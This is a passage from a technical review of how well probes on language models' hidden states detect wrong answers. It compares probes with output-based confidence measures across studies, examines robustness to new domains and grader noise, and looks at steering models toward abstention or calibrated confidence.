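Poor labels can also make a probe look better than it is. The share of answers marked right fell from 15.7 per cent with keyword labels to 5.5 per cent with careful grading. The keyword labels depended partly on how an answer was worded, and hidden states contain a lot of information about wording. A probe can therefore learn to predict these labels, even on new problems, without detecting whether the answers are correct.

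These results undermine the third premise wherever researchers haven't compared a probe with the text. They don't show that the text alone is generally enough. The Adenauer answer, for example, was complete and well formed, so features based on length and format would not have flagged it. Villuri and colleagues also say their result doesn't show that the activations contain no information.

*Operational Proto-Introspection* uses a more demanding test, comparing responses to the same question before either reaches an answer. In 73 test pairs of one right and one wrong response, the probe scored the right one higher 74 per cent of the time. Token probabilities and features of the question, used together, did so 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, so the internal signal appears to have a real advantage here.

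But on a second set of responses, DeBERTa, a small model trained as a text classifier, did about as well as the probe, with AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.740 on the test pairs and 0.738 for both over all pairs. A text classifier built on a Qwen model scored 0.095 lower than the probe, so the result of the comparison depends on how good the text classifier is. The probe's success also came almost entirely from pairs where the wrong response reached its answer sooner. It ranked 76 per cent of those pairs correctly, but only 52 per cent of the others, so it may have been detecting that a response was about to settle on an answer too early.

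### The case for probes in long answers

The best argument for probes is that most of the tests above suit output-based methods. A single probability summarises a one-word answer well, and a small model's fragments are easy to spot. In a long solution or a page of facts, most token probabilities concern wording, and no single one measures whether the conclusion is right. A probe can learn which part of the hidden state is relevant to whether the conclusion is right.

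Results on mathematical reasoning support this. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden state just before the final answer, using its solutions to one set of problems. They tested the probe on 580 solutions to 145 competition problems from other sources. It had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for the log-probability of the whole response, the best of the other confidence scores they tried. The interval for the difference ran from 0.090 to 0.197.

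The researchers repeated the test after training the model with DCPO, a method that improves its answers and its stated confidence separately. The probe still ranked answers better than the recalibrated stated confidence did (0.929 against 0.865), although the stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE. An operator who withholds a fixed share of answers would therefore prefer the probe. A careful reader of the written solutions might match the probe, since solutions that wander or break off are probably wrong more often, but this comparison doesn't test that.

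*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trains probes to flag hallucinated names, dates and citations in long factual answers as the model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label each item in the training answers as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

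On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. A second probe, which used small trainable additions to the model's layers, reached 0.90. Because these additions modify the model, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty during training to limit changes to its behaviour.

The gap of 0.16 is among the largest in favour of internal signals, but the labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude's labels on 84 per cent of them. In passages where the researchers had planted errors, the labelling method found 80.6 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged items. The method also counted items as hallucinated when the search found too little information, so a probe could score higher by recognising obscure names, whether or not they were correct.

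Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one model could detect made-up items in text from other models. They take this to mean that the probe picks up general patterns of hallucination. The result also weakens the claim that the model that wrote the text has private knowledge of its own errors, because a different model could detect them by reading the text. The detector is equally useful to an operator whether or not the model has that knowledge.

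Flagging items is different from abstaining, and the researchers treat abstention only as a proof of concept. Suppose the threshold wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct items, independently of one another, and the operator withholds any answer with a flagged item. An answer with 30 items, all correct, would be shown only about 4 per cent of the time. Withholding single sentences would discard less correct material, but the operator would then have to measure coverage by sentence instead of by question.

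The table lists the comparisons by task and rival. "Yes" under matched coverage means the study compared the signals at the same coverage, here by averaging over all coverages.

| Study | Task | Rival signal | Measure | Matched coverage? | Result for the internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kale | facts, logic, mathematics | stated confidence | AUROC, ECE | no | AUROC higher by 0.07 to 0.15; ECE lower by 0.06 to 0.18 |
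| Sarfati and colleagues | forecasts, Eternis-Forecaster 8B | stated confidence | AUROC, ECE | no | tie in ranking; ECE 0.044 against 0.093 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | forecasts, two GLM models | stated confidence | AUROC without leaks | no | higher by 0.110; the other gain, 0.055, could be chance |
| Sarfati and colleagues | competition mathematics | log-probability of the response | AUROC | no | 0.894 against 0.752; 0.929 against 0.865 after DCPO |
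| Subramani and colleagues | MMLU, tool calls, summaries | recalibrated output probability | AUC-EURO | no | higher by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.01 |
| Eusebi and colleagues | five multiple-choice benchmarks | highest option probability | AURC × 100 | yes | better in 41 of 45 cases, by up to 21.83 (combined signal) |
| Phillips and colleagues | short answers | semantic entropy | excess AURC | yes | probe worse on all three benchmarks; combination better on one, level on one, worse on one |
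| Villuri and colleagues | judging conclusions | yes–no margin | AUROC | no; about 90% against 81% right at half coverage, by calculation | higher by 0.076 at 0.6B and 0.008 at 8B |
| Villuri and colleagues | writing conclusions, 4B model | ten features of the text | AUROC | no | 0.818 against 0.947, strict grading |
| *Operational Proto-Introspection* | unfinished responses to one question | trained text reader | AUROC within questions | no | 0.740 against 0.719 |
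| Obeso and colleagues | names, dates and citations in long answers | semantic entropy | AUROC per item | no | 0.87 against 0.71 |

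## When an internal signal can be relied on

Most of the comparisons so far tested a probe on the same kind of question it was trained on. Users will also ask about other subjects, phrase their questions differently, and want other kinds of answer. A probe can then fail in three ways. It can get worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It can still rank them well while all its scores shift up or down, which puts the threshold in the wrong place. Or it may have learned a proxy for reliability, such as topic, length or difficulty, that correlated with right answers in the training data but no longer does.

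Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of questions right, both before and after the questions change. The scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and the operator has fixed the threshold halfway between their averages.

| What changes | AUROC | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.80 | 54% | 80% |
| the ranking degrades | 0.60 | 51% | 67% |
| all scores rise by one standard deviation | 0.80 | 83% | 68% |
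| all scores fall by one standard deviation | 0.80 | 23% | 90% |

When the ranking degrades, coverage hardly changes, so an operator who tracks only coverage would not notice that a third of the released answers are now wrong instead of a fifth. No other threshold restores the old accuracy at the old coverage. When all the scores rise by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount restores both. But the operator needs graded answers from the new source to know that the scores have shifted, since higher coverage could also mean that the new questions are easier.

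Suppose a probe recognises only a question's subject, which serves as a stand-in for whether the model will answer correctly. Half the questions are about geography, where the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is right 30 per cent of the time. Using the probe to release the geography answers and withhold the rest gives a selective accuracy of 90 per cent at 50 per cent coverage. The probe's AUROC is 0.81, which looks like a good reliability signal. If the questions then change so that the model gets 60 per cent right in both subjects, coverage stays at 50 per cent but selective accuracy drops to 60 per cent, the same as withholding answers at random.

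The error guarantees described earlier don't help in any of these cases, because they assume that new questions resemble the held-out ones.

### How much of the ranking survives

Researchers have disagreed about whether probes work on new material, and their tests are hard to compare. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found no two earlier papers that used the same combination of new datasets. They trained more than 2,000 probes under the same rules, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three of their test sets have short answers (science, trivia and conversational questions) and three have long ones (answers about medical research and two kinds of news summary).

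For each test set, they trained probes on 1,800 examples from one of five sources:

1. the test dataset's own training questions
2. a mix of other datasets, some from the same task and some from another
3. one other dataset from the same task
4. several datasets from a different task, such as summaries when the test is on trivia
5. one dataset from a different task

Their measure is the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. If AUC is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, then

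PRR = (AUC − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random)

A perfect signal has a PRR of 1, random rejection has a PRR of 0, and a signal worse than random has a negative PRR. On the ten answers used earlier, signal A has a PRR of 0.62 and signal B 0.72. The ratio also works when a grader gives partial marks, as in most of these tests.

The table gives Llama's results on short answers. The output probability is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. It needs no training, so its score is the same in every column.

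| Signal | Own dataset | Mix of others | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Small neural network, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Probe on attention patterns | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Distance-based probe with output probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
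| Output probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe is slightly better than the output probability when trained on the same dataset it is tested on, but clearly worse when its training data comes from anywhere else. For Gemma, the output probability beat this probe even on the probe's own dataset, by 0.64 to 0.58. After a shift, the only trained method that beat the output probability on short answers in either model was the distance-based combination in the table, trained on the mix, and its lead of 0.02 is small enough to be chance.

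The scores don't fall steadily from left to right. A probe trained on one dataset from the same task did worse than one trained on several datasets from a different task, so variety in the training data may matter as much as similarity. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their levels mix several differences, including answer length and difficulty. Most of the figures come from a single training run. When they repeated the middle-layer probe five times on three of the test sets, it averaged 0.22 after a change of task, compared with 0.30 in the first run.

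On long answers, the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on its own dataset and between 0.03 and 0.12 after a shift in the data, while the output probability scored −0.01. The probe had an advantage with the right training data, but little of it carried over to other data. This complicates the argument that probes are most useful for long answers.

Simple probes still worked when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them within each dataset, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness. The direction in which right and wrong answers differ seems to change between datasets. An operator therefore needs graded examples from the new source more than a more sophisticated probe, and may need new examples if the model is trained further.

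The choice of layer and tokens matters much more when a probe is used on a task it wasn't trained on. Averaged over both models and three test sets, a middle-layer probe scored 0.58 and a last-layer probe 0.52 when trained on the same dataset, but 0.25 and −0.05 when trained on another task. Reading only the last token of the response worked about as well as averaging over all its tokens on the same dataset (0.57 against 0.58), but worse after a change of task (0.09 against 0.25). More elaborate probes were no more robust. After a change of task, linear probes scored 0.26 when fitted gradually and 0.05 when fitted with an exact formula.

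To remedy this, Stacey and colleagues rely less on the probe for unfamiliar questions. Their program measures how far a hidden state lies from the training examples. For the closest questions, it gives the probe and the output probability equal weight. For any question farther out than half of the training examples, it uses the output probability alone. On short answers with Llama, this combination scored 0.66 on the probe's own dataset, 0.61 on the mix and 0.57 on the other three levels, where it did no better than the output probability. On long answers, the output probability is a weak signal, and the combination did worse on the probe's own dataset than the probe alone (0.20 against 0.32).

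### Sparse features on new questions

A feature that represents an abstract idea might work across subjects better than a dense probe. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* with answerability, meaning whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They searched about 131,000 SAE features in the chat version of Gemma 2 and trained dense probes, using the same 2,000 questions for both. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading comprehension set in which some passages lack the answer.

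The dense probes were right about 90 per cent of the time on further SQuAD questions, and the best features about 80 per cent, but neither worked reliably on other datasets. Several features and the probe did well on equations, some of which contained an undefined variable. A few features matched the probe on another set of short passages. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities' ages, though a few features still worked there.

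An earlier layer did contain useful features for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. An operator would need labelled examples from the new domain to find them, even though the features have readable meanings. Combining several features improved results on SQuAD but did no better elsewhere than the best single feature.

When the researchers trained on the yes-or-no questions instead, many of the results were much worse. The unanswerable questions in that set were made by pairing a question with the passage from a similar one, so they cover only one way a question can lack an answer.

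Heindrich and colleagues fitted each feature's scale and cutoff on the training questions and reported accuracy. Low accuracy on new questions could therefore come from a poor ranking or a misplaced cutoff, which would need different fixes.

### Changing one thing at a time

Datasets usually differ in several ways at once, and Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated some of these differences in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 US medical exam questions from MedQA and paired each with its right answer and with one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every question-answer pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. In the clinical-note style, a question about the most common cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

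The researchers showed each question and answer to four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and asked whether the answer was medically correct. A linear probe, trained only on the textbook style, read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Because the answers came from the exam and not from the models, the experiment tests how well a probe classifies supplied answers, which may differ from how well it detects a model's own mistakes.

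On new textbook questions, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.775. A change of style lowered it by 0.095 on average, with the largest drop for clinical notes. Testing on medical specialties that were absent from training lowered it by only 0.031. Changing the source of the questions lowered it more, by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, where the probes had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance.

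Question format doesn't explain the drop on MedMCQA. When Claude rewrote 100 of those questions in the MedQA format without changing the answers, AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the original set. Mishra and colleagues conclude by elimination that the most likely cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong options, though they didn't measure this directly. If they are right, the probe had partly learned to recognize what wrong options look like in MedQA rather than medical error itself.

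On the two larger models, P(True), which is computed from the model's outputs, matched the probe (Llama 3 8B) or came within 0.01 of it (Qwen2.5-7B). Its performance also dropped less than the probe's when the style changed. On the two smaller models, the probe beat P(True) by 0.04 and 0.05. Token entropy and agreement among sampled answers did worse than the probe on all four models.

The threshold failure also occurred, because the probes' scores shifted between styles. For one model, the best cutoff for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 in one style to 1.00 in another, so no single threshold could suit both, however good the ranking within each style. The average gap between score and accuracy (ECE) was 0.341. Rescaling the scores using other graded answers reduced it to 0.135, which is still too large for an operator to treat a score as a probability.

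*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) shows that a probe's threshold can fail in a new domain even when its AUROC barely changes. The probes detected a model's compliance rather than its errors, and their average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943 between domains. But a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in its own domain had a rate of 26 per cent or more in the worst 5 per cent of transfers.

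### Difficulty as a stand-in

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* gives a clear example of a stand-in. It tested a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. A probe read the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic problems, before the model stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for token confidence.

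But hard questions go wrong more often, and the length of the proof and of the prompt alone had an AUROC of 0.686. A second test used 1,164 new questions, all with longer proofs. There, token confidence and six facts about each question gave 0.681, and the hidden states gave 0.683. Using everything together gave 0.734. The gain of 0.053 has an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it could be zero. (One of the six facts was which option is correct. An operator wouldn't have that for a new question, so this baseline is a little too strong.)

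In the test described earlier, the probe ranked 74 per cent of same-question pairs correctly, a result that question difficulty can't explain. But the result has not carried over to school mathematics, where the probe picked the right response in 53 per cent of pairs, or to a sibling of the same model, where it did so in 57 per cent. The intervals for both figures include 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

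A probe that detects difficulty can still help an operator decide when the model should abstain, but if proof length works just as well, the operator doesn't need the activations. There is also no reason to expect a probe that has learned to recognise long proofs to work on questions that are hard because the facts are obscure.

### What the labels record

A probe learns to predict the grader's verdict, including the grader's mistakes. In an early run of the looped-model experiments on school mathematics, each response was stopped after 224 tokens, and 60.6 per cent of the answers were graded correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2 per cent of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many responses in the early run had been labelled wrong only because they were cut off, so a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to predict which solutions are long.

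Labels also depend on which answer the grader uses when a model keeps writing after it has answered. On the first set of logic problems, when the grader used the last answer, a classifier trained on the visible text did about as well as the probe on hidden states (AUROC 0.770 and 0.758). When the grader used the first answer, the text classifier scored 0.523, close to chance, and the probe scored 0.777.

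Stacey and colleagues compared two graders. One was AlignScore, a model that scores how well a response agrees with a reference answer, and the other was a large language model acting as judge. They trained the middle-layer probe on AlignScore labels in every case and changed only the grader used for testing. The table gives the share of the probe's PRR that remained after each shift.

| Answers | Grader in the test | Mix of others | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
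|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | AlignScore | 73% | 41% | 56% | 51% |
| Short | language model | 81% | 46% | 71% | 66% |
| Long | AlignScore | 9% | 22% | 38% | 12% |
| Long | language model | 42% | 42% | 42% | 24% |

For long answers, the probe appears to keep a tenth of its performance on the mix of datasets when AlignScore grades the answers, and two fifths when a language model grades them. A probe was also trained on the language model's labels and tested with AlignScore. It scored −0.08 on long answers from its own dataset, so the two graders evidently measure different things.

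One of the researchers compared pairs of responses by hand, 50 pairs for each of three datasets. AlignScore's ranking matched the researcher's in about 92 per cent of the science pairs but only about 66 per cent of the news-summary pairs. The language model's ranking matched in about 76 per cent of the news-summary pairs. The samples are small and only one person judged them, but the results suggest that nobody can say precisely how well a probe detects bad summaries until the grading improves.

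### Which errors get through

A good AUROC can conceal that a probe misses most errors of a particular kind. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted the wrong solutions of two Qwen3 reasoning models to hard mathematics problems. At points along each solution, they had the model continue several times, usually 8 or 16, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They then distinguished three cases:

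- In a capability gap, the success rate is at most 10 per cent at every point tested, including the start.
- In a solution lost partway (a "PIT" in the paper), the rate is above 10 per cent early on, but from some step onwards it never is again.
- In a near miss, the rate is still above 10 per cent at the last point tested, although this attempt ended in a wrong answer.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Its scores closely matched accuracy, with an ECE of 0.014 for one model and 0.024 for the other. A threshold of 0.5 still released most of the wrong answers in two of the three groups.

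| Wrong answers released at a threshold of 0.5 | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost partway | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe can be well calibrated and still accept wrong solutions because most of the solutions were right. Of 100 solutions that a perfectly calibrated probe scores at 0.8, 20 are wrong, and all 20 pass a threshold of 0.5.

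The order of the three groups is unfortunate for an operator. A second attempt might correct a near miss but will rarely help with a capability gap, so abstaining is the sensible response to a capability gap. Yet the probe released about three quarters or more of the errors in that group.

Probes trained differently on the same hidden states can rank wrong solutions differently. A second probe read the same states, but its training labels for wrong solutions were based on how often the continuations had succeeded. In the 8B model, the first probe scored a solution lost partway above a near miss 76 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the second. But the second probe was worse at the main task of telling right solutions from wrong ones. The probes also differed in other parts of their training, so the labels may not fully explain the difference in ranking.

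Some grading errors remained in the data, such as an answer of "true" marked wrong because the reference answer was "yes". Correcting them lowered the release rate for capability gaps in the 8B model from 79.7 to 77.9 per cent, so the errors don't explain the pattern.

### Errors the model repeats

Errors that a model makes consistently and with confidence are the hardest to catch. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They tested how well several signals separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

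| Signal | SciQ, consistent errors | SciQ, other errors | TriviaQA, consistent errors | TriviaQA, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
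| Same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Semantic entropy must fail here, for the reason given earlier. Output probability has nearly the same problem, because a model that gives the same answer every time usually assigns it a high probability. The probes do best, but they also lose 0.13 to 0.18. Their scores somewhat overstate how well probes would normally do, because Tan and colleagues trained the probes for this test only on consistent errors. An ordinary training set would contain many easier errors, which a probe could learn to rely on.

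All of these signals depend on what the model has learned. If it has learned the false claim that Adenauer was Chancellor in 1970 as firmly as it has learned true facts, the computation behind that answer may look just like the computation behind a correct one. The errors that Cheang and colleagues studied fit this description, since they resembled correct answers internally. When the model also has the right answer available, as in the errors that Simhi and colleagues collected, its hidden state may contain some trace of the conflict that a probe could detect. When the model has only the false belief, the evidence against it has to come from outside the model.

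A second model is one such source. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on consistent errors. A probe on Llama 70B had 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination used only the second model's hidden states. The gain came mostly from running the answer through a larger model, which requires extra compute.

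Larger models may need such help more. Across Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors. A signal that detects a small model's errors well could do worse on a larger model for this reason alone.

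### What to check in a reported result

A reader should first compare the methods' accuracy at the same coverage (the share of answers released), using the coverage an operator would choose. *Operational Proto-Introspection* makes this comparison for a probe that reads the reasoning up to the final-answer line. At 70 per cent coverage, 92.6 per cent of the released answers were right when the probe determined what to withhold, compared with 88.4 per cent when length and token confidence determined this. That is about 32 errors instead of 50 among some 430 released answers. At 95 per cent coverage, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

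The baselines should use everything available to the operator without activations, including features of the visible text. In the same experiments, the probe that read only the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable once the baseline included the finished answers and the level of agreement among four samples. Subhnil and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.81, but eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was real but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance. Stacey and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the papers they surveyed had no strong training-free baseline, and 61 per cent had no strong trained one.

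Tests on new domains should include both near and distant ones, since the distance-based method in Stacey and colleagues' table went from 0.59 on the mix of datasets to −0.14 on a single dataset. More than half of the surveyed papers tested only one type of shift. The correctness labels should come from a grader that was not used to train the probe, and a sample should be checked by hand, especially for long answers.

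Finally, researchers should fix the threshold, the layer and the analysis before they see the test results. Mishra and colleagues report an average loss of 0.095 from a change of style, but they picked the best layer for each style on the test questions. When they chose the layer using only textbook questions, as an operator with no other data would have to, the loss was 0.160. In the looped-model study, whether the hidden states added anything beyond difficulty depended on how the computer broke ties when dividing the questions into groups. The interval for the gain excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orderings.

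## From a signal to a model that abstains

A signal in a model's hidden states doesn't by itself change what the model does. In one test on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as predictions and matters of opinion, with a balanced accuracy of 97.4 per cent (its average accuracy on the two kinds). The model itself declined only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions. It declined 27.4 per cent of the answerable ones, perhaps because it didn't know some of the answers. The probe's task may have been easy, though, because the two kinds of question came from different sources and could have differed in style.

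Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar gap in medical triage. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazards (45 per cent) and about 16 per cent of the harmless cases. A linear probe on its hidden states separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers calculated a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting the model's detection rate from the probe's AUROC, which are different measures. By the bell-curve method used earlier, a probe with that AUROC would detect about 97 per cent of the hazards at the model's own false-alarm rate, so the fairer comparison of detection rates gives a gap of about the same size.

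The probe may have succeeded partly by recognising where a case came from. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A detector that could only tell doctor-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of 0.83. The model's detection rate is also uncertain, because a program searched its replies for keywords and could have missed warnings phrased in other ways.

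An operator can act on such a signal by filtering answers outside the model, by steering the model's activations, or by training the model.

| Method | Cost before use | Extra cost per question | Who can change coverage later | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on an output score | graded questions to set the threshold | from nothing to ten more answers | whoever runs the filter | text or token probabilities |
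| Filter on a probe | graded answers and one fit | one small calculation | whoever runs the filter | activations |
| Steer the activations | labelled examples and a search for layer and strength | one vector addition, sometimes with many extra replies | whoever runs the model | activations, to read and change |
| Train the model to decline | a training run | none | mainly whoever trains the model | weights |
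| Train the model to state better confidence | graded answers, a probe and a training run | a few tokens | anyone who sees the stated number | weights during training, then only text |

A filter only has to predict errors. In the triage example, a program could send every case with a high probe score to a doctor, whatever the model wrote. Steering and training have to change the model's behaviour, so they can fail even when the signal is accurate.

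The main drawback of filtering is usually that the program throws away an answer, but the operator can adjust the threshold without changing the model.

### Steering the activations

Basu and colleagues tried several ways of making the models act on the hazard information. They added a vector to the hidden states, calculated by subtracting the average state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones. They also raised the activity of 20 SAE features associated with hazards. Another model, Steerling-8B, computes its replies through 33,732 named medical concepts, which the researchers could turn up or down.

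| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Added vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Added vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Suppressing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Only the strong vector did clearly more good than harm, and it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers also appear to have tested it on the same cases they used to build it, which would favour the vector. The SAE result is weak evidence against SAE features in general, because the researchers trained their SAE only on the tokens of these 400 cases and its features were hardly sparse, with an average of 1,455 of 16,384 active at each token.

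Steering a model to decline should be easier than steering it to a correct diagnosis, because declining requires no knowledge. Kazei tested this on Qwen3-1.7B by pushing the hidden state at the last prompt token along a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. When the push was 0.9 times the length of the hidden state, the model began its reply like a refusal, typically with "As of", on 97 per cent of the questions it had originally answered wrongly. Only 30 per cent of the replies were actually refusals, because the model often wrote "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with such words, without changing the hidden state, produced about the same share of refusals.

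The same push damaged right answers, of which 57 per cent stayed right and 30 per cent became wrong. At these rates, if an operator applied the push to 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, 57 of the right answers would stay right, 30 would become wrong and 13 would become refusals. Of the wrong answers, 30 would become refusals and at most 10 would become right. Selective accuracy would fall from 50 per cent to between 36 and 43 per cent, even though the model answered fewer questions. These figures are rough because Kazei tested only 30 replies of each kind.

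Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. Pushes no longer than the hidden state vector turned 30 to 40 per cent of its wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for random directions. A much stronger push turned 87 per cent into refusals. Kazei found no comparable way to make Qwen's answers more accurate by pushing along a probe's correctness direction.

Steering a model with the same strength on every question mostly changes how often it declines, as it did when Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 towards low confidence. To better select which questions the model declines, the operator would have to steer only where a detector predicts an error. But an operator with such a detector could withhold those answers without steering.

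A feature that detects unfamiliar material may also fail to control how the model responds to it. Ferrando and colleagues found some features in Gemma 2 that were active on known names and others that were active on unknown ones. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model. The best feature distinguished known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe reached 0.887, but the difference could be due to chance. Steering the feature did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse.

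Switching off the top 200 features together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of switching off random features. Grading by Claude showed that the intervention, which had looked successful, had made the model invent more. Wrong answers about known names had risen from 62 to 77 per cent, and right answers had fallen from 8 per cent to none. The model's low starting accuracy left little room for right answers to fall, but the rise in wrong answers is enough to show that a test of steering has to grade the answers and not just measure a change in behaviour.

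Features selected for predicting errors may also be hard to use as controls because steering them more strongly does not reliably increase the effect. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered features at three strengths while models answered multiple-choice questions. For one group of selected features, the effect grew steadily with strength in only 51.8 per cent of cases, compared with 46.6 per cent for random features.

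Other results are more favourable. Simhi and colleagues found that steering reduced errors when the model had the right answer available, but not when it lacked the knowledge. Steering the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, made at most 7 per cent of right answers worse. Steering the whole hidden state did much more damage. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report in *Where Confabulation Lives* that directions associated with made-up facts about unknown entities can change a model's behaviour with minimal disruption. So the damage depends on the direction and on where the operator applies it.

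### Steering stated confidence

An operator can steer the confidence a model states, instead of making it decline, and let a program or user set the threshold. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied why stated confidence is often wrong in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model attempt every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the predicted and actual shares was 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence.

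The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy that it does not use when stating its confidence.

However, perpendicular weights don't prove that two scores are unrelated. If two numbers in the hidden state nearly always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second will have perpendicular weights but nearly the same scores. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them almost as far apart as random sets, which makes it less likely that the two probes had missed some shared direction. But this also compares weights, not scores. The clearer evidence is that the stated confidence was badly calibrated while the probe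 predicted accuracy well.

Asking for an answer and a rating together made the mismatch worse. Miao and Ungar compared directions for high confidence and high accuracy, each calculated by subtracting averages. The cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chances, and −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their published prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the hidden state before the model had written either the rating or the solution. The reversal therefore seems to come from the instruction to solve the problem, not from reasoning the model had already done.

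Their method for correcting the stated confidence has two stages:

1. A probe reads the prompt and predicts how often the model will be right. This prediction is the target.
2. In a separate pass, the model only rates its confidence, and a program steers it by whatever amount produces the target on average.

For example, Llama's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 45 per cent without steering and 29 per cent with steering at a strength of −0.5. If the probe predicted a 29 per cent chance of success, the program would steer at about −0.5 and then average 50 sampled ratings.

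On the MATH benchmark, steering reduced expected calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These are large gains, but steering is meant to make the ratings match the probe's prediction, which the program has already calculated. An operator could show that prediction to the user directly and avoid generating 50 ratings per question. Steering could help abstention only if the steered rating ranked answers better than the probe did, and nothing in the method suggests that it would.

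### Training a model to state the probe's score

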